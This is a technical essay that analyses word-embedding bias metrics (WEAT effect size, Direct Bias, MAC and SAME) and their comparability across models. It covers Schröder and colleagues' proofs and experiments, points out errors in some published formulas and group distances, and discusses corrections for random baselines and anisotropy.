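The group distance multiplies every score, so a word at the same angle to the line between the groups gets a 0.77 in one model for every 0.45 in the other. Different maxima alone are not always a problem, since a thermometer that stops at 50 degrees and one that stops at 100 can agree about a room at 20. But the multiplication affects ordinary words as well as hypothetical ones at the extremes, which makes the failure much more serious than the definition alone suggests.

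Within one model and one pair of attribute lists, the group distance is the same for every word, so it does not change how occupations rank. It does not change the sign of an association either, because a distance is never negative. But a score of 0.10 for "engineer" in one model and 0.08 in another does not show that the word is more male in the first.

### The WEAT effect size

The effect size d meets the requirement that the per-word association fails. For two target lists of equal length, it can't go above 2 or below −2, whatever the attribute words. This follows from the earlier formula d = Δ / √(σ² + Δ²/4), where Δ is the difference between the list means. The variance σ² can't be negative, so the denominator is at least half the size of Δ, and d is at most 2 in size. Schröder and colleagues reach the same bounds by solving an optimization problem. To show that d can actually reach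 them, they give every word in X the same vector and every word in Y its exact opposite. (For lists of unequal length the bounds are wider, but they still don't depend on the attribute words.)

The maximum requires only that all the words in X have the same score and all the words in Y share a lower one. If every word in X scores 0.1001 and every word in Y scores 0.1000, d is 2, the same as for scores of 0.50 and −0.50. So the ends of the scale are fixed, but they don't correspond to any particular amount of association.

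For the other requirement, suppose that each target list contains one word with an association of 0.10 and one with −0.04. Both lists have a mean of 0.03, so the difference between them is 0. The standard deviation over all four words is 0.07, and

d = (0.03 − 0.03) / 0.07 = 0

All four words are biased, but d has the value that people read as "no bias". It misses both the skew (the words lean towards group A by 0.03 on average) and the stereotype (two of them lean the other way).

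Such lists can occur in practice, because two different words have the same association whenever the difference between their vectors is at right angles to â − b̂. In a space of 300 dimensions, that leaves 299 independent directions in which the words can differ. The example is unusual because each list mixes male-leaning and female-leaning words instead of following the stereotype. A researcher who put both male-leaning words in X and both female-leaning words in Y would get a d of 2.

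The WEAT effect size, d, can miss skew even when the word lists are well chosen. Adding the same constant to every association raises both means equally, so their difference and the standard deviation stay the same. The shifted occupation model, in which even "nurse" leans male, therefore had the same d as the original. If a debiasing method moved every job 0.15 towards men, no WEAT effect size computed on those jobs would change.

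The formula also leaves d undefined when all associations are equal, because the standard deviation is then 0 and d is 0/0. This happens both when every word scores 0.20 and when every word scores exactly 0, the one case in which a trustworthy score has to give a definite result. Schröder and colleagues call this "highly problematic".

Exact equality almost never occurs in real vectors, so the undefined case rarely arises. But because d ignores scale, the tiny associations left by thorough debiasing can cause a similar problem. If every association in the occupation example were divided by 1,000, hardly anyone would call the words biased, but d would still be 1.86.

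### The Direct Bias

The Direct Bias meets the first requirement. Each target word contributes a value between 0 and 1, so the average stays in that range whatever the attribute words are.

Whether the score is trustworthy depends on the bias direction, g. With one pair of attribute words, each scaled to length 1, g can be the difference between their vectors, and a target word is at right angles to g exactly when it is equally similar to both. With several pairs, g comes from a principal component analysis, which subtracts the midpoint of each pair and then finds the direction along which the attribute vectors vary most. That direction is not necessarily the one that separates the groups.

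Schröder and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in two dimensions. With simple numbers, it has these four attribute vectors:

| Pair | Group A | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| 2 | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) |

Group A is always on the left and group C on the right, so the horizontal direction separates them. But the principal component is vertical, because the vectors differ more in that direction. Both pairs have their midpoint at the origin, so the analysis directly compares the summed squares of the coordinates, which are 4 horizontally and 16 vertically.

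A target word at (0, 1) has cosines of 0.89 and −0.89 with the two words of group A, and the same two values in reverse order with group C. Both means are 0, so the word is unbiased by the definition, but it lies along the principal component, so its Direct Bias is 1, the maximum. A word at (−1, 0) has a mean cosine of 0.45 with group A and −0.45 with group C. Its association of 0.89 is the largest the group distance allows, but its Direct Bias is 0.

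This could arise if the vertical direction stood for formality, pair 1 were "gentleman" and "gal", and pair 2 were "guy" and "lady". These pairs are badly matched. Swapping the words for women gives "gentleman" and "lady", and "guy" and "gal". Each pair then differs only horizontally, so the principal component is horizontal, as it should be. The counterexample therefore fails the condition that counterparts should differ only in their group, but real pairs never meet that condition perfectly either. Schröder and colleagues say in their preprint that the direction is likely to be misleading if the variance within the groups is greater than the difference between them.

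The proof also relies on averaging over the attribute words. The word at (0, 1) is much closer to one member of each pair than to the other, and it counts as unbiased only because these differences have opposite signs and cancel. The definition allows this cancellation across attribute words but not across target words. This is partly justified because the attribute words are only stand-ins for a group, while a target word may matter in its own right. But someone who cared about each pair separately would not call this word neutral.

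### MAC and the four verdicts

MAC isn't trustworthy because it doesn't contrast the groups. Two examples with the words "she", "he" and "secretary" prove this. Suppose first that "she" and "he" point in opposite directions and "secretary" is at 60 degrees to "she". Its cosines are 0.5 with "she" and −0.5 with "he", so the distances are 0.5 and 1.5. MAC is their mean, 1, which is the value for no bias, even though the word is strongly biased. In the second example, "she" and "he" are 60 degrees apart and "secretary" lies exactly between them. It is equally similar to both, but MAC is 0.13, which counts as severe bias.

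The range of MAC also depends on the attribute words. For two groups, a target word's MAC is 1 − ŵ · m, where m is the average of â and b̂, so it can range from 1 − ‖m‖ to 1 + ‖m‖. With one attribute word per group, the range is 0.08 to 1.92 if the two words have a cosine of 0.7, and 0.29 to 1.71 if they have a cosine of 0.

In their November 2021 preprint, Schröder and colleagues had concluded that MAC is comparable if there are fewer attribute words than dimensions. Some target vector is then at right angles to all the attribute vectors, and in their proof they took its MAC to be an extreme value. But its MAC is 1, which is in the middle of the range, so they were right to reverse their conclusion in the 2022 text. Even in the earlier version, where they viewed MAC more favourably, they argued "against using the MAC score at all".

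| Score | Magnitude-comparable | Unbiased-trustworthy | Reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-word association | no | yes | the group distance sets its maximum |
| WEAT effect size d | yes | no | leanings within a list can cancel, and a shift of all words has no effect |
| Direct Bias | yes | no | the principal component can point the wrong way |
| MAC | no | no | its range depends on the attribute words, and it doesn't contrast the groups |

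The same researchers designed another score, SAME, to meet both requirements.

### Three experiments on language models

Schröder and colleagues also checked whether these failures occur in practice, using 25 attribute words per gender. They first compared the associations of stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and in OpenAI's first GPT model. The two groups of jobs were clearly distinct in DistilBERT, but their associations had similar distributions in GPT.

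They then compared two selections of job titles within DistilBERT. The male and female jobs were fully separable in the smaller selection and almost separable in the larger one, yet the smaller selection got the lower effect size.

Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose X has two words with associations of 0.20 and 0.02, and Y has two with associations of −0.02 and −0.20. The lists don't overlap, their means are 0.22 apart and d is 1.55. If X instead has three words at 0.10 and one at −0.01, and Y has three at −0.10 and one at 0.01, the lists overlap and their means are only 0.145 apart. But d rises to 1.67, because most words in each list have identical scores. In an extreme case, two lists of eight words can be completely separate and have a d of only 0.52, if seven words in X lie just above all of Y and the eighth is far above them.

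The lower score is a mistake if separability is the right measure of how severe a bias is, as the experiment assumes. But the formal definition doesn't include that standard. It only classifies a set as biased or not, and both selections of job titles are biased. A defender of WEAT could also reply that d measures the gap relative to the spread, and that this really was greater for the larger selection. The experiment changes the words and not the model, so it bears more directly on comparisons between word lists than between models.

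Schröder and colleagues found that the effect size d was high where the groups were separable or nearly so, and low where they were alike. They infer that large differences in d still reflect significant differences in bias. They recommend reporting the p-value as well and using WEAT for "qualitative bias analysis (or confirming biases)". Their evidence therefore allows the claim that DistilBERT is more stereotyped than GPT about these jobs, but it doesn't justify much confidence that scores of, say, 1.5 and 1.7 reflect different amounts of bias.

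The next experiment was meant to measure how much the group distance varies between models. These are the published values:

| Model | Group distance as published |
|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.198 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 0.235 |
| DistilBERT | 0.433 |
| ELECTRA (base generator) | 0.518 |
| BERT (base) | 0.568 |
| GPT | 0.728 |
| GPT-2 | 0.842 |
| BERT (large) | 1.123 |
| ALBERT (base) | 1.123 |
| XLNet (base) | 5.206 |

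The last figure is impossible under the formula. A mean of vectors of length 1 has a length of at most 1, so two such means can't be more than 2 apart. Most likely, the calculation averaged the vectors without first scaling them to length 1. If so, the other nine values are probably wrong too, even though they are below 2, because they would partly depend on the lengths of each model's vectors.

The theorem doesn't depend on the table, because it requires only that the group distance can differ between models. But the table was the evidence that the difference is large in practice, and it can't support that claim. If the correctly scaled distances in two models were 0.40 and 0.44, for example, per-word associations would be off by about 10 per cent, which might not matter much, whereas distances of 0.20 and 0.80 would make the comparison worthless. Anyone who compares associations between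 models can check how large the difference is by calculating the two distances from the attribute vectors they already have.

In their last experiment, Schröder and colleagues examined the bias direction in BERT. They took the difference vector for each of 25 gender pairs and checked how well these directions agreed with one another and with the principal component. The directions agreed very poorly with one another. The principal component mostly reflected two of the 25 pairs, which were very different from the rest. Without those two pairs, it represented the other 23 better.

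Two pairs out of 25 can determine the first principal component if the directions of the other 23 are almost unrelated. Each of those 23 adds variance in a different part of the space, so the direction that the two pairs share can have more variance than any other. Pairs with longer difference vectors also count for more, because the analysis adds up squares. A Direct Bias score computed with all 25 pairs would have measured how far words lean along whatever those two pairs had in common. Comparing the individual directions before relying on the component takes little computation and can reveal this problem. If the directions agree only weakly, a single one may not be enough, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing method already uses several components.

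Weak agreement between the pairs is also a problem for the per-word association, because it too measures a word along a single direction, â − b̂. Two pairs are less likely to dominate an average than a principal component, but an average of 25 nearly unrelated directions doesn't represent any of them very well. Both formal requirements apply to whatever attribute lists are chosen, so a score can meet them with lists that have little in common.

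### Whether one biased word makes a set biased

The verdict against d depends partly on the strict definition of a biased set. Schröder and colleagues defend this definition on the grounds that an individual bias can hurt someone even if most words are unbiased or biases cancel on average. This is persuasive for a system that sorts CVs, because a woman whose application for an engineering job is ranked too low isn't helped if a man's application for a nursing job is ranked too low as well.

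The argument that opposite leanings should not cancel is less persuasive for research on texts. A historian may want to know whether newspapers associated paid work as a whole more with men than with women. The opposite leanings of individual jobs should then cancel, and a score that prevented this would measure something else. Cancelling is also appropriate in WEAT, which tests whether two lists differ in the way that a particular stereotype predicts. A d of 0 is a valid result of that test, but people misread it as "no bias of any kind" when they use a low d to certify a debiased model.

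Taken literally, the strict definition also makes every real set of words biased, because two average cosines will practically never be exactly equal. Even random vectors would count as biased. The definition therefore can't distinguish a mildly biased model from a severely biased one, and the trustworthiness requirement concerns a score of exactly b₀, which almost no measurement will produce.

Users need to know whether a score close to b₀ means that all biases are small, and trustworthiness doesn't guarantee that. For example, a score that averages the absolute values of the per-word associations is trustworthy, because the average is 0 only if every association is 0. But if one of the 327 occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues used had an association of 0.50 and the others had 0, the score would be 0.0015. That is above 0, as trustworthiness requires, but a reader would conclude that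 the model had almost no bias. Reporting the largest individual association next to the average would deal with this better than any requirement about b₀.

The requirement is still useful as a minimum. It excludes scores that can show no bias however many words are strongly biased, as d can when each word list mixes words from both sides of a stereotype. Such a score is unsafe for checking whether debiasing worked, even for someone who would tolerate a single biased word in hundreds.

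### Why equal extremes are not enough

Schröder and colleagues describe fixed extreme values as "a necessary condition for such comparability", which is a weaker claim than their label "magnitude-comparable" suggests. A score without fixed extremes fails, but a score with them might still fail for another reason, just as two exams marked out of 100 can differ a great deal in difficulty.

The effect size meets the condition, yet it can't tell the original occupation model from the halved one. The Direct Bias offers a clearer example, because the proof covers every value of the exponent c from 0 upwards. Suppose that two target words have cosines of 0.50 and 0.05 with the bias direction in model P, and 0.30 and 0.30 in model Q:

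| Exponent | Direct Bias of P | Direct Bias of Q | More biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.275 | 0.300 | Q |
| c = 2 | 0.126 | 0.090 | P |

Both versions of the score range from 0 to 1 in every model, and both are magnitude-comparable, yet they rank the models differently by bias. The choice between them depends on whether one strongly biased word is worse than two moderately biased ones, which is a judgement about harm and can't be derived from a proof about extreme values.

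## SAME, a score built to pass both tests

The per-word association is trustworthy, and the only reason it is not comparable is that the group distance multiplies every word's score. SAME, short for "Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings", divides that factor out. Schröder and colleagues introduced it in their 2021 preprint and have revised it since. In the 2024 version of *The SAME Score*, they conclude that it "can be compared between different embedding models".

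### Dividing by the group distance

A word's association s(w, A, B) equals cos(w, â − b̂) × ‖â − b̂‖, where â and b̂ are the mean unit vectors of the two attribute lists. Dividing by the group distance leaves only the cosine:

s(w, A, B) / ‖â − b̂‖ = cos(w, â − b̂)

With male words as list A, this is the cosine of the angle between the word and the direction from the average female vector to the average male one. It lies between −1 and 1 in every model. To score a whole list T of target words, SAME drops the signs and averages:

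SAME(T) = mean of |cos(w, â − b̂)| over all w in T

The result lies between 0 and 1. The four occupations had associations of 0.10, 0.06, −0.12 and −0.04. If the group distance is 0.5, dividing by it gives 0.20, 0.12, −0.24 and −0.08, and SAME is 0.16. If the distance is 0.8 instead, SAME is 0.10.

The formula closely resembles the Direct Bias with c = 1. Both average the absolute cosines between target words and a direction, and they are identical when there is only one pair of attribute words, each scaled to length 1. With several pairs, the Direct Bias takes its direction from a principal component analysis, whereas SAME uses the difference between the group means. This avoids the problem in the counterexample with the badly matched pairs, where SAME is 0 for the word that was equally similar to both groups and 1 for the word that leaned as far as possible towards one group. The Direct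 Bias gave these words scores of 1 and 0, respectively.

### Separating skew from stereotype

SAME responds to both skew and stereotype but doesn't distinguish them. The 2021 preprint therefore adds two components. The skew component is the mean of the word scores with their signs kept, and the stereotype component is their standard deviation. This is how they work on the four invented occupation models, if all of them have a group distance of 0.5:

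| Model | SAME | Skew | Stereotype | WEAT d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.86 |
| Halved | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.86 |
| Reordered | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.79 |
| Shifted | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.86 |

The halving and the shift towards men both change SAME but not d. SAME's components also show that the shifted model has as much stereotype as the original and differs only in skew. Schröder and colleagues note that neither component is reliable alone, since each can be 0 while words are biased. The two are reliable together because both are 0 only if every word scores 0.

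The printed formula for the stereotype component contains a mistake, however. The text describes a standard deviation, which means averaging the squared deviations and then taking the square root. The formula instead takes the root of their sum and divides by the number of words:

(1/|W|) × √(sum of squared deviations) = standard deviation / √|W|

Here |W| is the number of words, so the result shrinks as the list grows. For the original model it gives 0.086 instead of 0.172. Listing every occupation twice would lower it to 0.061 without any change in the bias, and a list of 258 words with the same spread would score 0.011. Models can still be compared on one fixed list, because every model's score shrinks by the same factor, but scores from lists of different lengths can't be. An ordinary standard deviation is therefore a better choice for anyone using the component.

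A more basic limitation is that SAME cannot distinguish a stereotype from its reverse. A model in which "engineer" leaned female and "nurse" male by the original amounts would also score 0.16. This is reasonable for a general check on a model, since either leaning could harm someone. But SAME is the wrong tool for testing whether a text repeats a particular stereotype, unless the signed word scores appear with it.

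### More than two groups

For religion, Schröder and colleagues used attribute words for five groups: Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist. No single line connects five groups. SAME takes one of them as a reference and finds the direction from its mean vector to each of the other four. These directions usually overlap, so the method removes from each one whatever part the earlier ones already cover. That leaves four directions at right angles to each other. If a word's cosines with them are c₁ to c₄, its score is

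√(c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₄²)

By Pythagoras's theorem, this is the length of the projection of the word's unit vector onto the subspace in which the groups differ. The length is 0 exactly when the vector is at right angles to every difference between groups, meaning that the word is equally similar to all of them, so SAME is trustworthy. SAME is also magnitude-comparable, because the maximum length is 1 whatever the attribute vectors are, reached when the word's vector lies entirely within that subspace. The proof requires at least as many dimensions as groups, a condition that word embeddings meet in practice.

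The 2021 version added the sizes of the parts, whereas the 2024 version takes the square root of the sum of their squares. A word halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the 2021 formula gives it a score of 1.41, above the supposed maximum of 1, and the 2024 formula gives it exactly 1. The preprint's proof of the maximum is wrong because it subtracts lengths as if the two short sides of a right-angled triangle added up to the long one. The two versions therefore give the same scores for two groups but put scores for three or more on different scales.

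The choice of reference group changes the individual cosines but not the total. Where two directions overlap, the shared part counts only towards the earlier one. A low value for the Hindu direction, for example, may mean only that it overlaps heavily with the Muslim direction and that the Muslim direction came first. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking how strongly the directions correlate before interpreting the individual cosines.

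Both proofs also assume that the groups' mean vectors differ. If two groups have the same mean, every word is equally similar to both, so a trustworthy score should be 0, but SAME is 0/0, which is undefined. As with the similar gap in the WEAT effect size, exact equality is unlikely, but near-equality can also cause problems.

### 330 models with known biases

Proofs cannot show whether a score tracks anything a model has learned, so Schröder and colleagues tested this by training models with biases they chose. They took 258 occupations from Bolukbasi and colleagues' list and assigned each a probability of appearing with a male pronoun. They put the occupations into 30 sentence templates, such as one about a worker enjoying "his" or "her" lunch, and trained BERT to fill in the missing pronoun.

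They drew the probabilities from normal distributions with 11 different means, from 0.25 to 0.75, and six standard deviations, from 0.10 to 0.35. The mean controlled the skew, and the standard deviation controlled the stereotype. There were five models for each of the 66 combinations, 330 in all. They also measured how readily each model filled in male or female pronouns in 20 new templates. They call this the unmasking bias and used it as a benchmark for what a good score could achieve.

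For individual words, the average correlation with the training probabilities, reported as R², was about 0.4 for both the per-word association and SAME, about 0.1 for the Direct Bias and about 0 for MAC. The first two had to tie because within one model they differ only by a constant factor. The result supports contrasting the groups, but it can't show whether to divide by the group distance. The correlations varied widely between models, and in some, even the better scores captured little of a bias that the model had demonstrably learned.

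Schröder and colleagues think the Direct Bias performed poorly because it uses principal components. The principal component and the difference of means were on average 10.9 degrees apart where the Direct Bias did about as well as SAME, and 17.6 degrees apart where it did much worse. That fits their explanation, but 17.6 degrees is not a large angle. It adds about 30 per cent of a word's component in some other direction to the score, which does serious damage only if the words vary much more in that direction than in gender. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, which is that the Direct Bias discards the sign and so had to predict how far each occupation was from an even split instead of which way it leaned.

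For whole lists of occupations, SAME tracked both the spread and the average size of the unmasking bias better than the WEAT effect size did, and the stereotype component tracked them better still. Only the skew component correlated significantly with the average leaning, and that correlation was modest (0.21).

The comparison with WEAT was not quite fair, though. Schröder and colleagues sorted the occupations into WEAT's two target lists by real-world stereotype ratings. But they had assigned the training probabilities at random, so a model might have learned that nurses are mostly men and engineers mostly women. WEAT was therefore used to test for the usual stereotypes in models trained on different ones. The experiment shows that SAME can find a bias nobody predicted, which is an advantage, but not that it measures a predicted stereotype better than WEAT.

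The most relevant result for comparisons between models comes from the sets of five. Each set shared the same gender probabilities and differed only in the randomly generated sentences, so its models should have had similar scores. For each model, Schröder and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the 258 word scores. They then worked out the percentage difference between the five models and averaged it over the 66 sets:

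| Score | Average difference between equally biased models |
|---|---|
| Direct Bias | 0.306 |
| WEAT (per-word association) | 0.150 |
| SAME | 0.121 |
| Unmasking | 0.096 |

SAME differs from the per-word association only in dividing by the group distance, so the fall from 0.150 to 0.121 is due to that division, which removed about a fifth of the variation. Some variation was unavoidable because the random sentences really did differ. That amount was roughly 0.096, judging by the unmasking figure, and the division removed about half of the variation above it.

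This is good evidence for dividing by the group distance, but the case was easy because all five models started from the same BERT and learned from almost the same sentences, so their vector spaces probably stayed similar. The group distance could differ far more between BERT and GloVe, which would make the division more useful. But every other property of the two spaces could also differ far more, and the division corrects only for the group distance.

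*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) argues that fine-tuning reshapes the vector space, so undivided cosine scores may change for geometric reasons even when the bias doesn't. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* found a difference between some fine-tuned models and their base model, then repeated the test after centring the vectors and after removing their strongest components. The difference was unstable and in some cases changed sign. That study used average similarities without contrasting men and women, so its result doesn't transfer directly to SAME, but anisotropy can affect SAME too.

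### Smaller samples

In the preprint, Schröder and colleagues also tested how much each score changes when computed on a random half of the 258 occupations. They divided each change by the width of the score's range. SAME changed by 0.0016 on average, the Direct Bias by 0.0018 and the WEAT effect size by 0.0397.

MAC was the most stable, at 0.0010, although it had shown almost no relation to the biases in the models; a score can be stable because it barely responds to anything. Dividing by the full range also makes scores that use only a small part of it look more stable. For random halves of 258 words, an average change of 0.0016 implies that the individual word scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. WEAT divides by the standard deviation, so its scores spread over much more of its range, and the same amount of sampling noise looks larger.

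In the 2024 version, Schröder and colleagues repeated the test with whole texts as targets, using 10,602 short biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender. They compared the scores for the full set with those for random samples ranging from 20 per cent (2,120 biographies) down to 1 per cent (106). SAME was the most stable of the three scores tested, but only slightly more stable than the Direct Bias, while WEAT fluctuated much more.

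WEAT was at a disadvantage here as well. The experiment sorted occupations into two lists by the gender balance in each sample, and with only 106 biographies an occupation can easily switch lists by chance. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that lists chosen by hand would reduce the problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence against building WEAT's lists from small samples than against the effect size itself.

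They also compared scores for bare job titles with scores for half of the biographies. SAME differed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.113 for WEAT (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and 0.114 for the Direct Bias. SAME again changed least, but 0.045 is not small when the four occupations had a SAME of only 0.10 or 0.16 and random vectors in a model the size of BERT would average 0.029. Someone who measured one model with job titles and another with biographies could easily mistake the change of text for a difference in bias.

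### What the division hides

Whether to divide by the group distance depends on what counts as bias. Suppose one model has an average association, ignoring signs, of 0.06 and a group distance of 0.2, while a second has an average association of 0.16 and a group distance of 0.8. SAME is 0.30 for the first model and 0.20 for the second, so the first is more biased by this score, even though its average association before division is less than half as large.

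A system might rank CVs by their cosine with the word "engineer". The advantage of a CV full of male words over one full of female words then depends on the undivided difference in cosine, which SAME removes. If all the vectors in the first model are close together, every other difference between CVs may also be small, and a gap of 0.06 can change the ranking as much as 0.16 does elsewhere, so dividing is fairer. But if the model separates men and women only weakly and other topics normally, dividing exaggerates a bias that has little effect on the ranking. The group distance alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

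Debiasing raises the same question. Suppose a method halves the gender component of every vector, including those for "he" and "she". If these components are small to begin with, the group distance roughly halves, and so does each target word's cosine with the gender direction. The per-word association is the product of the two, so it falls by about 75 per cent. SAME falls by about 50 per cent, and the WEAT effect size hardly changes. All three results are correct, so there is good reason to report the group distance and the undivided associations alongside SAME.

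SAME is also less reliable when the group distance is small. Schröder and colleagues report a distance of 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa. Their table of distances is doubtful, but a model with that value would have all its associations multiplied by about five, and the difference between its two mean vectors might be mostly noise.

The amount of noise is easy to estimate. Suppose the attribute words have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another and are split at random into two lists of 25. Each mean keeps some of its words' quirks, so the two means will be about √(2 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.2 apart, even though the lists don't differ in gender. With eight words per list, the distance is about 0.35. SAME would treat the meaningless direction between these means like any other and return an ordinary-looking score. Matched pairs such as "he" and "she" reduce the problem because many of their quirks cancel.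 Researchers can check their lists by swapping the members of randomly chosen pairs between them and recalculating the distance. If it hardly falls, the lists don't define a usable gender direction.

### Random vectors do not score zero

SAME's minimum of 0 is also easy to misread, because a vector pointing in a random direction is almost never exactly neutral.

Take a random vector of length 1 in n dimensions. Its n squared components add up to 1, and no direction is special, so its squared cosine with any fixed direction averages 1/n. With many dimensions, the cosine itself has nearly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so random vectors have an expected SAME of about

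√(2/(πn))

The baseline also rises with the number of groups. With five groups, the shadow falls on four directions instead of one, and a random vector has a little of its length in each. These are the averages for random vectors:

| Dimensions | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.188 |
| 300 | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| 768 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.068 |

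These dimensions are common. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* alone tests a GloVe model with 100, a word2vec model with 300 and a BERT model with 768. Suppose the GloVe model had a SAME of 0.09 for gender and the BERT model had 0.06. The GloVe score would be barely above the 0.080 that random vectors would get in its space, while the BERT score would be about twice its baseline, yet the usual reading would be that GloVe is more biased. Comparisons within one model can go wrong too. Random vectors in BERT's space would get 0.068 for five religions and 0.029 for two genders. If BERT scored 0.068 for religion and 0.05 for gender, only the gender score would be above its baseline, even though the religion score is higher.

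Two possible corrections are to subtract the baseline or to divide by it. For GloVe and BERT, subtracting gives 0.01 and 0.03, and dividing gives 1.1 and 2.1, so both reverse the original ranking. The two corrections don't always agree. With scores of 0.20 in 100 dimensions and 0.12 in 768, the first model is more biased after subtracting (0.12 against 0.09), but the second is more biased after dividing (2.5 against 4.2 times the baseline). Subtracting also overcorrects when words lean strongly one way, because random variation then lowers about as many scores as it raises. Reporting the score with its baseline avoids having to choose a correction, and a ranking that holds under both corrections is safer than one that holds under only one.

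Real word vectors don't spread evenly in all directions, so the formula is only a first approximation. A better baseline is the SAME of several hundred words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, calculated with the same attribute lists. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak make a similar comparison using neutral words and words about humans in general. In the test with flowers and insects, the stereotypically matching words were somewhat closer to the targets, but the neutral words were almost as close. They conclude that comparing an average with its theoretical value is misleading without such controls. For occupations, words such as "resident" or "neighbour" would be a stricter control than "gravel", since any word for a person may have some gender component.

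Strictly, a score corrected in this way no longer meets the requirement that SAME was designed to meet, because its range now depends on the attribute vectors. If random words score 0.08 in one model and 0.03 in another, subtracting those scores gives ranges of −0.08 to 0.92 and −0.03 to 0.97. This seems acceptable. Hardly any real word list comes near a SAME of 1, so a fixed maximum matters less than knowing what an ordinary list would score.

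An average baseline doesn't show how far a score must exceed it to mean anything. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by testing whether names and other words are associated more strongly than chance would produce. The researchers left the name vectors in place, rotated all the other word vectors together at random and recalculated the associations, repeating this 10,000 times. Rotation destroys any link between the two sets but preserves the arrangement within each.

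The same procedure would work for SAME, with the target words rotated and the attribute words fixed. In n dimensions, the average score over many rotations is always √(2/(πn)), but the standard deviation depends on how similar the target words are to one another. In 300 dimensions, the average is 0.046, and the standard deviation for four unrelated words is 0.017. If the four vectors point in almost the same direction, their individual scores rise and fall together, so the standard deviation is 0.035 and adding more words like them doesn't reduce it. Occupations tend to have similar vectors, so their standard deviation is probably somewhere in between. A SAME of 0.10 for the four occupations would then be between 1.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above the average for random rotations.

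## The case for correcting the vector space first

SAME divides out one difference between models, the distance between the groups. But models also differ in how all their vectors are spread through the space, and some researchers argue that comparing cosine scores across models means little without first correcting for this.

### Crowded vectors

If a model's word vectors were spread evenly across all directions, two words picked at random would have a cosine near 0. Ono, Ross and Saiki, in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, drew 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models and averaged the cosines within each model. The average was 0.059 in word2vec, 0.821 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2, the last equivalent to an angle of about 4 degrees between two vectors.

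This crowding is called anisotropy, and it changes what a given cosine means. Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) gives the example of a word whose vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If the average between random words is 0.99, the word's uses are less alike than two random words, despite the high cosine.

Models newer than GPT-2 (2019) can have equally crowded vector spaces. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a baseline cosine of 0.988 for 20 emotionally neutral sentences in Gemma-3, one of Google's small models. No model in that study gave opposite emotions a negative cosine, and the 0.322 between "happy" and "sad" was among the best separations.

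### What a shared component does to each score

A simple model of crowding makes it possible to work out the damage. Suppose that every word's vector, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a component that all words share and a remainder at right angles to it. The shared component makes up a fraction ρ of the squared length. Then

cos(u, v) = ρ + (1 − ρ) × cos(u′, v′)

where u′ and v′ are the remainders. If the remainders of random words have an average cosine of 0, the words themselves have an average cosine of ρ.

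In the per-word association, the two ρ terms cancel, leaving 1 − ρ times the association between the remainders. The shared component also cancels in the group distance, leaving remainders of length √(1 − ρ), so the distance shrinks by that factor. SAME is the association divided by the distance, so it shrinks by a factor of (1 − ρ)/√(1 − ρ) = √(1 − ρ). The Direct Bias shrinks by the same factor, since its direction comes from differences between words, which don't contain the shared component. The effect size d is unchanged, as it was in the halved occupation model.

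| Model | Mean cosine ρ | Factor for per-word associations, 1 − ρ | Factor for SAME and Direct Bias, √(1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.808 | 0.899 |
| Contrastive BERT | 0.386 | 0.614 | 0.784 |
| Contrastive RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.725 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.179 | 0.423 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.046 | 0.214 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.055 |

(The contrastive models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with extra training that pushes the vectors of different sentences apart.)

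Suppose all seven models had learned the same stereotypes, and "engineer" would have an association of 0.10 in each without crowding. With crowding, it would score 0.094 in word2vec, 0.018 in BERT and 0.0003 in GPT-2. A SAME of 0.16 for the four occupations would fall to 0.155, 0.068 and 0.009, making word2vec look about 18 times as biased as GPT-2. Crowding makes MAC overstate bias instead. It multiplies MAC by 1 − ρ, so a list with a MAC of 1, the value for no bias, would score 0.003 in GPT-2 and look extremely biased.

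SAME is magnitude-comparable by the formal definition, but the proof covers every possible target vector, including one that points exactly from the female mean to the male mean. No word in GPT-2 has such a vector. In the simple model, only 0.055 of each word's length lies outside the shared component, so no word can score above 0.055. The formal maximum is 1 in every model, but the maximum for actual words is 0.97 in one model and 0.055 in another. Dividing SAME by the average score of random words from the same model would cancel this factor, but subtracting that average would not.

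The calculation casts further doubt on Schröder and colleagues' published group distances. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.997 are only 0.08 apart, and the averages of two word lists would normally be closer still, but the published distance for GPT-2 is 0.842. Vectors from a different layer of the network could explain part of this very large gap.

### Why the effect size moves as well

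The effect size d can be compared across models without correction only if crowding affects all words equally, and the measurements suggest that it doesn't. If what remains of the vectors after removing the shared component were spread evenly over GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the cosines between random vectors would have a standard deviation of about (1 − 0.997)/√768 = 0.0001. The measured standard deviation is 0.003, roughly 30 times as large. The measured value is 10 times the expected value in BERT, but only 1.4 times in word2vec. The crowded models must therefore have strong directions other than the shared one, or words that differ in how much of the shared component they contain.

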